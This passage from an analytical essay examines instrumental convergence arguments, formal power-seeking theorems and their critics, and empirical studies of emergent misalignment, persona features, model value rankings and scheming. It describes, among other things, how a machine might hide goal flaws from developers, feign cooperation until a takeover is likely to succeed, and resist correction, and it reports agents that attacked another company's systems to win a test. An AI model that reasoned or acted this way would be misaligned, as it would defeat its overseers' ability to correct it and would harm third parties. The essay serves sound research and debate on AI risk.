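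Resources are useful because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to gather far more than it needs to run its own mind, even if it had no use for the social status that people often seek through wealth. A machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use material from distant stars to build computers that planned the planet's affairs better, and to build stronger defences around it. If it could send out spacecraft that copied themselves, it would need only one successful launch, so the expansion could be worthwhile even if each new star helped very little. The argument depends on expansion taking this little effort, and it is weaker for a machine without such technology or with powerful rivals.

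### The difference between useful and pursued

An agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to have. In a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He also warns against making it true by definition that power is useful to everyone. Defining "power" as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up would do this, but free birthday candles are useful to everyone in the same sense.

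Another philosopher, David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its supporters often argue only for the first. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good reply to anyone who infers the third claim directly from the first. It doesn't apply to a machine that wants only paperclips, which has no other values to hold it back.

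### Three outcomes against one

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a mathematical proof. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and a small example shows how it works. Suppose engineers are about to switch off a machine. If it lets them, the only outcome is that it stays off. If it stays on, it can make paperclips, calculate pi or water tomatoes. We don't know the machine's goal, so we give each of the four outcomes a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so in three cases out of four the machine does better by staying on.

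The independent draws simplify the example, but the theorem doesn't require them. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, to the four outcomes. In 6 of these, the highest reward goes to "off", and in the other 18 it goes to something the machine can do only if it stays on.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. As Thorstad presents their definition, the power of a state *s* is:

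Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state it is already in, which the formula subtracts. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit. In the example, suppose each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the machine stays for good in whichever outcome it chooses. The power of being off is then the average of a single reward, 1/2, and the power of being on is the average of the best of three rewards, 3/4.

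The general theorem compares the sets of futures an agent can reach from different states. If one set contains a copy of the other, perhaps with different labels, the state with the larger set has at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. A second result is that moving towards the larger set tends to be the best choice if the agent can't reach those futures any other way.

These results assume that there are finitely many states, that rewards depend only on which state the agent is in, and that the agent perfectly maximises its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. To apply the theorem to shutdown, one usually treats being off as a single state that the agent can never leave. "Most" refers to rearrangements of the rewards and doesn't account for designers choosing some rewards over others. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but didn't prove, that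 agents who care almost as much about later rewards as about earlier ones would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### What the counting leaves out

One of Thorstad's objections uses the same counting to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains ten outcomes and staying out of it leads to three others, the best of the thirteen is in Dreamland about 77% of the time. By the theorem's logic, most machines would choose to go there.

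Anyone who accepts this conclusion must also accept that the danger is easy to remove. The alternative, which is surely right, is that a sensible machine would treat all ten dreams as much the same. But then we can't predict its behaviour by counting outcomes, and we have to ask what its goals are. So the figure of three in four isn't the probability that a real machine would resist being switched off. A better argument, which doesn't depend on counting, is that developers build machines to get things done, and a machine that is off or dreaming can't do most of the things they might build it for.

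Thorstad also objects to treating an agent's goal as though it had been drawn at random, which ignores the influence of its designers. A man who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favour one of the three bad options, but nobody concludes from this that he will probably harm her. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that an agent can seek power in Turner's sense and still switch itself off if it most prefers that.

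His objection that the theorem relies on too simple a picture of the mind is less convincing. He says that reinforcement learning captures only a small part of human thought, and that a machine able to overpower humanity would presumably think in more sophisticated ways. But the theorem is about which actions would be best for an agent with certain rewards, regardless of how the agent reasons. The objection succeeds only if a more sophisticated machine would also have values that rewards for states can't represent.

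*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* tries to prove a more general result, assuming only that an agent assigns some value to each final outcome and chooses whatever has the highest expected value, not that it collects rewards step by step. The paper finds that many options can't be ranked by power. If one option lets an agent choose between tea and coffee and another lets it choose between a train and a bus, we can't say which it will take without knowing what it wants. But if some option would let it bring about any outcome it liked, no other option could lead to a better outcome, whatever its goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people most.

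### Random desires

In the published version of *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how a superintelligence would behave if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He finds that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires and choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

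In the draft, he calls this superintelligence Sia and assumes that each complete way the world could go has a random value for her, independent of the others. In a one-off decision between two actions, she is then equally likely to prefer either. When she has three or more options, actions with predictable results are slightly more likely to be the best for her. An action that is certain to lead to one particular world could have a very high or very low value, while the value of an uncertain action is an average over many worlds, and averages are seldom extreme. In one of his illustrations, which has three actions, her chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

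The bias towards more choices has the same source as the result about switching off. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for later ones. She compares one prize with the best of all the others, so she will probably wait. Gallow shows that this bias differs from a desire to survive. In another game, Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to choose safety.

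He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Even if Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she may be very unlikely to do either.

One reader of the draft argued that in a more realistic setting, most agents with random desires would begin by gaining technology and resources, because these would give them more control later. Gallow replied that there may be more such plans, but they also tend to leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then objected that Gallow's result about pairs of actions applies to complete plans, when the first move is what matters. A plan that begins with building better tools may be no more likely to suit Sia than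 any other single plan. But if most of the best plans begin that way, she will probably start by building tools.

Other readers questioned the assumption that Sia's values for different worlds are unrelated, which I think is the more serious problem. Under that assumption, knowing how much she values a world with a trillion paperclips doesn't help us predict how much she would value a world with a trillion and one. She could find a world she values highly just as easily by blinking a light at slightly different times as by conquering a galaxy, since either would give her new worlds with new random values. An agent with a goal that people could describe would usually value similar worlds similarly, and would gain much more from the galaxy than from the light. So Gallow shows that we can predict very little about an agent if we know nothing about its desires, but his result applies less to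 machines with recognisable goals. He concludes that researchers need to find out what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

### Whether an agent would keep its goals

Gallow's model supports goal preservation better than it supports anything else on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between outcomes A and B, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose B. There are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets B. If the values she assigns to these results are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best result is one in which she keeps her desires.

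Bostrom's argument assumes only that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now, not that its desires are random. He thinks keeping the same goals may matter more to a software agent than survival. The agent can move to another computer or copy itself, and its goal can still be achieved if the copy shares it. But if an agent with the goal of making paperclips survives and loses that goal, its survival doesn't help get paperclips made.

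A machine with a harmless goal could still come into conflict with its developers. If they discover a mistake in the goal, they will want to correct it. The machine can predict that the correction would leave its current goal unfulfilled, so it has a reason to hide the mistake or stop them from fixing it.

An agent might change its own goals for reasons other than threats and promises. It might drop part of a complicated goal because that part is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify the storage it takes up, or change its values because one of its final goals is to become compassionate. People who decide to have a child often expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children at the time. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become people who care about a child this way, or may want to be parents and accept the change in their values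 as part of parenthood.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument concerns only the first. In one of their examples, Ronya aims to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a piece of cake on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so there seems to be no time at which she neglected the means to a goal she had.

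In the online discussion of the paper, one critic answered with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic thinks she is irrational if she doesn't press it on the first day, because she knows that the wall won't be blue otherwise. She would be failing to take a necessary means to a goal she still has. The paper's defence is that means-rationality doesn't forbid people from setting themselves up to fail at something that will no longer be their goal when they fail.

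I find the critic more convincing if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue. She cares about the state of the wall on the second day, and changing what she wants won't make it blue. The defence works better if her goal is only to avoid failing at whatever she wants at the time.

Another participant expressed a similar difference mathematically. Let *V*₀ be the score that an agent's present goal gives to each state of the world, and *Vₜ* the score given by its goal on day *t*. An agent could maximise the sum of *V*₀ over all future days, or the sum of *Vₜ*. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, or make ten today, then change its goal to baking cakes and bake fifty a day for the other nine days. The first rule gives 100 for keeping the goal and 10 for switching, so the machine keeps it. The second gives 100 for keeping the goal and 460 for switching, if a cake counts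 as much as a paperclip. A machine that followed the second rule would try to give itself the easiest goal it could find.

Southan, Ward and Semler include neither rule in their argument, and they don't predict that machines will abandon their goals. In the discussion, one of them agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He also found it plausible that developers will build AI systems that protect their goals, perhaps because humans do so and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. For anyone worried about AI, this concession matters more than the timing problem, because a machine that tends to protect its goals can be dangerous whether or not rationality requires it to protect them. But if the timing problem is real, we can't assume that every rational superintelligence, however strange, will have this tendency.

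Some readers thought the dispute was about what a goal is. If a man says his goal is to finish a report but doesn't care whether he finishes it, we would doubt that it is really his goal. The author replied that a goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and that a machine with no feelings or well-being might lose nothing by giving one up. This may be true, but a machine that chooses actions by predicting how many paperclips will exist will reject a change to its goal that leads to fewer, even if it feels no loss.

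### How much an agent would want

An agent that wants to survive, keep its goal and gather resources might still harm no one, depending largely on how much it wants. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal by making success more likely, but it is hard to say what we should compare the action with. Sharadin thinks an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative.

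Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This gives us no reason to avoid Brett unless those are his only options. Similarly, almost any agent would do better by acquiring extreme amounts of resources than by acquiring none, but few agents will have to choose between the two. It would be more worrying if extreme amounts were always better than moderate ones, but Sharadin says that this is false for many goals. A man who wants a stick of gum that costs a dollar is no more likely to get it with a million dollars than with one. If he wants to be middle-class, having a million may make that harder.

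Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Gathering energy doesn't in itself count any of the sand on a beach, so on this view it doesn't promote the goal of counting it. But by the same standard, filling a car with petrol wouldn't promote the goal of visiting one's mother. Sharadin notes that supporters of this view usually combine it with an account based on probability, which brings back the question of what to compare.

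Bostrom's reply to the gum example is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again with better instruments. Each check would make it slightly more certain of success, so if it had nothing better to do and acquiring resources had no downside, it could keep acquiring them forever to run more checks. The man with a million dollars likewise has a slightly better chance of getting his gum, since he could pay someone to open the shop if it was closed. Sharadin is therefore wrong that the chances are exactly equal. But the improvement is so small that even a slight downside or risk would outweigh it, so his conclusion about easy goals still holds in ordinary circumstances.

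Bostrom's main examples are goals that no amount of resources would complete, such as calculating the decimals of pi. Sharadin replies that even for such goals, having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. He would like to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail in ways that leave him worse off than a modest attempt would. This is a fair description of his own situation, but whether it applies to a superintelligence depends on how difficult and risky the pursuit would be for it.

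### From wanting resources to harming people

Suppose a machine can cooperate with people and make a million paperclips, or it can try to seize everything. If the attempt succeeds, it will make a billion paperclips. If it fails, people will destroy the machine before it makes any. These figures are invented, but they show that the machine's choice depends on how much more it could make by seizing everything, how much it would lose if it failed, and how likely it is to succeed.

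First suppose the goal is unbounded, so that every extra paperclip is worth as much as the last. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected result of the attempt is *p* × 1,000,000,000 paperclips, which is more than a million whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 1,000. If the fighting would destroy half of what the machine hopes to gain, *p* has to be greater than 2 in 1,000. With so much to gain, even a destructive war that the machine will probably lose looks worthwhile.

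Now suppose the goal is bounded: the machine wants a million paperclips and places no value on any more. Cooperation gives it a 99.9% chance of getting them. Even if a successful seizure would guarantee the million, it makes sense for a machine with the same abilities and opportunities as before to attempt one only if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than 99.9%.

A bounded goal therefore protects people as long as they can resist. It protects them much less from a machine with a decisive advantage, which might seize everything to remove the last 0.1% of doubt that it will achieve its goal. The goal would be safer if it also gave the machine a reason to stop. Gallow mentions a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources or rebuilding itself would only delay the delivery.

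The calculation also leaves out any concern the machine might have for people. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares included such concern in a 2015 model, which Thorstad describes. In the model, a machine divides its resources among separate regions of the universe and tries to maximise the total value of what happens in all of them. It will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever this lets it achieve more elsewhere. It will also strip a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that anything happening in that region could make to the total. People could therefore lose everything even if they live in a region the machine cares about.

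Thorstad finds the result about indifference unsurprising and compares it to how he treats coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. He points out that designers could make the machine care a great deal about the region where people live, and it would then bring in resources from the other regions. The model shows that a small amount of concern may not be enough, but not that designers would fail to build in more.

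In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says that a machine could be misaligned in harmless ways, for instance by slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea. To be catastrophic, it would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering them. But overvaluing tea is harmless only if the tea's total value is limited. If every extra cup is worth as much as the last, and the harm to people counts only up to some fixed amount, enough cups will outweigh that harm.

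He suggests several ways to avoid such trade-offs. Designers could cap the value the machine can gain, make it risk-averse or have it ignore plans that people would probably consider catastrophic. They could also multiply the value of each plan by the probability that people would not judge it catastrophic. In the unbounded case, suppose the machine was sure to succeed but there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that people would not judge its plan catastrophic. The billion paperclips would then count as 100,000, so it would prefer to cooperate and make a million. A rule like this could work if the machine estimated the probability honestly and could not manipulate the people whose judgement it was predicting. Designers would also have to build the rule into the machine correctly, and a mistake there could be as serious as a mistake in its goal.

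A machine that depends on people loses more from conflict with them, because its losses include whatever it would have gained from trade. These losses can also shrink over time. A machine with the unbounded goal might have a 1% chance of success today, which is enough to make an attack worthwhile. But if it expected that chance to reach 50% in a few years, it would do better to wait, and until then it would have good reason to behave like a machine that never meant to attack.

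## What trained AI models show about capability and values

During training, a model that behaves well only while people can punish it may look the same as one that cares about them. *AI Alignment Is Impossible* (April 2026), an essay in the online magazine Persuasion by a philosopher who works on the foundations of moral reasoning, argues that no amount of training can settle which kind a model is. Developers reward good actions and punish bad ones, hoping the model will learn not to do bad things. The same rewards and punishments could also teach it not to get caught, or to behave well only when humans can punish it.

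Philosophers call this problem the underdetermination of theory by data. For example, the rule 2*n* gives 2, 4, 6 and then 8, while the rule 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) gives 2, 4, 6 and then 14. Multiplying the added part by other numbers gives infinitely many more rules that agree on the first three numbers and disagree on the fourth. In the essay's example, a machine that has learned not to pave over Phoenix for a solar farm might pave over Tucson, because infinitely many principles would protect Phoenix but not Tucson.

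The essay concludes that alignment is impossible, but its argument shows only that training does not guarantee it. The same argument applies to arithmetic, which models do learn from a limited number of examples. It also applies to children, and the essay grants that they eventually grasp moral teaching. Following Hume, the essay holds that people draw on an evolved sympathy to reach moral conclusions. The result of teaching therefore depends a lot on the learner's existing tendencies, and neural networks tend to learn some rules much more readily than others.

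### Why counting goals is not enough

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the reasoning that treats a goal as if it were drawn at random: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect Xs unless there is a strong reason not to. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) argues against the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's version, which is about schemers, models that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. On this argument, almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn the same rewards. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

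Belrose and Pope reply with a parody in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 different functions get all 992 examples right. That number has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems. By the counting argument, the network should memorise its examples and fail at everything else. In practice, such networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

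Networks that fit their training data but fail on new examples aren't hard to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found them by rewarding networks for doing poorly on new examples. In one case, ordinary training produced a network that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly, while nearby networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly scored below 53% on a task where guessing would score 50%. Training is evidently much more likely to produce some solutions than others, so we can infer almost nothing about how likely bad goals are from how many there are. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he prefers a looser argument, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer give the possibility substantial weight. This is a weaker claim, but we still can't determine by counting how much weight scheming deserves.

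However, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural networks' bias towards simple rules helps intelligent behaviour spread to new situations much more than it helps good values to spread. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how this can happen by training a program to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand edge, so its ability had carried over to the changed levels without its apparent goal. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem, which is encouraging as long as developers know what to vary.

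Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a true inner goal that training could get wrong. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, which in its pond are nearly always flies. They think the puzzle has no precise answer and that evolution didn't need one, because it only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. But people worry about superintelligence because it might meet situations unlike those in its training. A black pellet could harm a frog that swallows it, whether or not we say that dots were the frog's goal. Belrose and Pope call it an open question which patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

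They offer another example to show that optimising an inner score needn't lead to scheming. A hospital system generates many plans for an operation, estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. They argue that, given more and more plans to choose from, the system would pick one whose risk it underestimates, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than blackmail the hospital. This is plausible if the system scores plans by their resemblance to past cases, but the example is less reassuring if the system predicts what its plans will cause, since blackmail might really prevent lawsuits.

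Belrose and Pope also draw on AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument, discussed earlier, that fully separating goals from abilities is inefficient. Millidge explains in *orthogonality is expensive* that a specialised network can produce an action in one step, whereas a fully separated system has to search for a plan that suits whatever goal it has. Belrose and Pope infer that training is unlikely to produce a "goal slot" whose contents someone could replace without affecting the rest of the model. If they are right, changing a trained model's values without damaging its abilities should be difficult.

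### Insecure code and general malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that very narrow training can greatly change a model's values. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they then asked the model about other subjects, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to broad bad conduct "emergent misalignment".

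Betley's team also trained a model on almost identical flawed code, but presented it as material for a computer security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. The model must therefore have learned something from the intention that the examples implied. Unsafe code suggests malice or indifference when it is given without warning, but not when a student has asked for it.

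Wang and colleagues at OpenAI obtained the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly greater effect than absurdly wrong advice. They also ran the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Before it was trained on bad advice, it scored only 7% on their measure of misalignment and had no general tendency to malice. So a model can learn a good deal of ordinary decency from human writing before anyone trains it to refuse harmful requests.

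The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model saw no examples of bad advice and only received a score for each answer. A score carries far too little information to describe a malicious character. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had some representation of such a character, and that training only had to select it.

They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they call the toxic persona. Strengthening this feature in ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions made them behave better. Some of the misaligned reasoning models wrote about having a "bad boy persona" while working out their answers.

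Later experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of internal directions, shared by four unrelated subjects, in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Training a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers based on them did. Perhaps text about villains makes a model misaligned only when the model is trained to give the villain's answers itself.

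These experiments support both sides of the dispute over the orthogonality thesis. Critics such as Heylighen can point out that a model's values do not vary one at a time. The rule "write insecure code, but be decent about everything else" fits all 6,000 examples, yet training produced a model that behaved badly in many other ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. So learning does favour some principles over others, as Belrose and Pope say, but here it favoured an undesirable one.

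Defenders of the thesis can reply that the malicious model is still largely the same network, with the same pretraining. A few thousand examples made it malicious, and Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples could reverse the change in the insecure-code model. If good values were an essential part of the model's ability, this should have been much harder. The links between values may even make the change easier, because altering one feature affects many kinds of conduct at once. Nobody has shown that the feature can hold arbitrary goals, so it isn't quite a goal slot, but it is closer to one than Belrose and Pope's argument suggests.

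We don't know exactly how much ability a model loses when it becomes misaligned. Wang and colleagues limited their interventions so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, but a coherent answer can still be less intelligent than the original model's. Domingues and colleagues warn that the usual tests don't clearly distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. They built a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures both. For nearly every harmful training set, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. These comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the harmful answers caused the misalignment in the other models, rather than further training itself.

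For the benchmark, Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong. In earlier work by Wang and colleagues, training on insecure code led more to seeking control and violating privacy, while training on bad advice led to directly harmful recommendations. Wang and colleagues also found that models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. A model's values are therefore linked, but some are linked much more closely than others.

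*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could again turn the model bad and good repeatedly. This makes it doubtful that fine-tuning gives a model a lasting new character. It also doesn't support the view that capable models must have good values, since small details in the data can switch a model's behavior between good and bad.

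Developers also can't assume that good behaviour in tests means they have removed the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cue. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, which would make it hard to learn to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, but this tendency evidently doesn't prevent it.

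The misaligned models' character is also relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that present methods will produce weird preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their case for alien preferences rests on an analogy with evolution and not on evidence. The models in these experiments do seem to resemble villains in human stories. They recommend robbing banks and would like to rule the world, and none has a single alien goal such as making paperclips. But researchers have since induced emergent misalignment by training models on aesthetic preferences and on scatological answers, which few people would have predicted. A model that learns from human writing may adopt a recognisable character for strange reasons.

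### Whether preferences become coherent with scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied which values language models have when researchers haven't deliberately altered them through fine-tuning, and whether more capable models have more definite values. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and repeated each question with the options in the opposite order.

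A model with coherent preferences should be able to rank the outcomes without going round in a circle, as the man with the apples, bananas and cherries did. Since models sometimes answer the same question differently, Mazeika and colleagues describe the value of each outcome to a model, which they call its utility, by a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

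P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(*k*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *k*. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 1/2, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these curves to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted others. They predicted better for larger models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

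More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from much of the same text. If capability itself made values converge, that would be evidence against the orthogonality thesis, but to find out, researchers would have to train equally capable models on very different text.

Some of the shared values were not ones that developers would have chosen. To compare human lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving *N* lives with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, saving one Japanese life has the same utility as saving ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They found roughly this ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o, although its answer to a direct question may be that it has no such preference. GPT-4o also ranked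 its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The *AI Values Dashboard* of Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) continues these measurements and reports clear differences in which people, companies and countries AI systems favour.

Other results were mixed for safety. Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, which is not what we would expect if capability alone made models want to dominate. But they also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will want to keep their goals. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. A model may say it would rather not change without doing anything to prevent the change.

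Studies in 2026 cast doubt on how much these rankings reveal. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it when that outcome is improved. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After discarding unclear cases, they had 100 sets and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one in the same set.

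On average, only 59.5% of the resulting sequences rose without a reversal. The models understood the ladders themselves, since they picked the better of two rungs about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. Coherence didn't consistently increase with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised the scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it.

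The test is strict because each sequence has six steps. If reversals were independent, a reversal rate of about 8% per step would be enough to lower the score to 59.5%. Most of the sequences rose overall, and a rung's position helped predict the model's choices. So the models have preferences of a sort, but these are less consistent than the earlier results suggested. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which human writers disagree, and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing the contradictions in the text they learned from.

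Preferences also depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no particular task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region were worth one in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Because these rates are calculated from logarithmic curves, they are very sensitive to small changes in utility. In the example of Japan and the United States, a change of only 0.9 in the difference between the two utilities would change the rate by that much. The ten-to-one figure for GPT-4o is therefore better evidence that the model had a bias than of how large the bias was.

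Even a stable preference might not motivate a model to do anything. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, but naming an option only states a preference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate texts from Chinese. Each prompt told the model that a sponsor would pay for some outcome if the model's work was judged the best. The model had ranked that outcome highly in some cases and low in others.

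The models' stated preferences were consistent enough that rankings fitted to them predicted 94.4% of the choices Zhou and Ackerman had set aside for testing. Yet judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work.

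This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a ranking as a list of goals, because the orthogonality thesis is about goals that guide action. A model that ranks Japanese lives above American ones might never act on that ranking. But Zhou and Ackerman also found that work done for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no cause. So some values do affect what models do, even when no one tells them to act on those values. The values that developers train models to act on may have more influence than those that researchers infer from thousands of hypothetical choices.

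The good behaviour of released models is also weak evidence that capability brings good values. If companies withhold capable models that behave badly, the capable models that people use will tend to behave well whether or not capability improves values.

### What agents do to succeed

In 2026, AI agents attacked another company's systems as a means of getting a high score on a test. Bostrom and Omohundro predicted this pattern for AIs given harmless assignments.

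We can't tell from the attack what the agents' final goals were, if they had any. They might have wanted a high score for its own sake, or they might have wanted to do whatever their users asked and misjudged what the users would allow. Or training that rewarded success might have given them a habit of getting past obstacles, with no goal that would outlast the task. The damage to the other company would be the same in each case, but the agents would respond differently to correction. Agents that wanted to please their users would stop once they learned that the users objected, while agents that wanted the score would have a reason to continue secretly.

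## Whether a superintelligence would trade with humans or take from them

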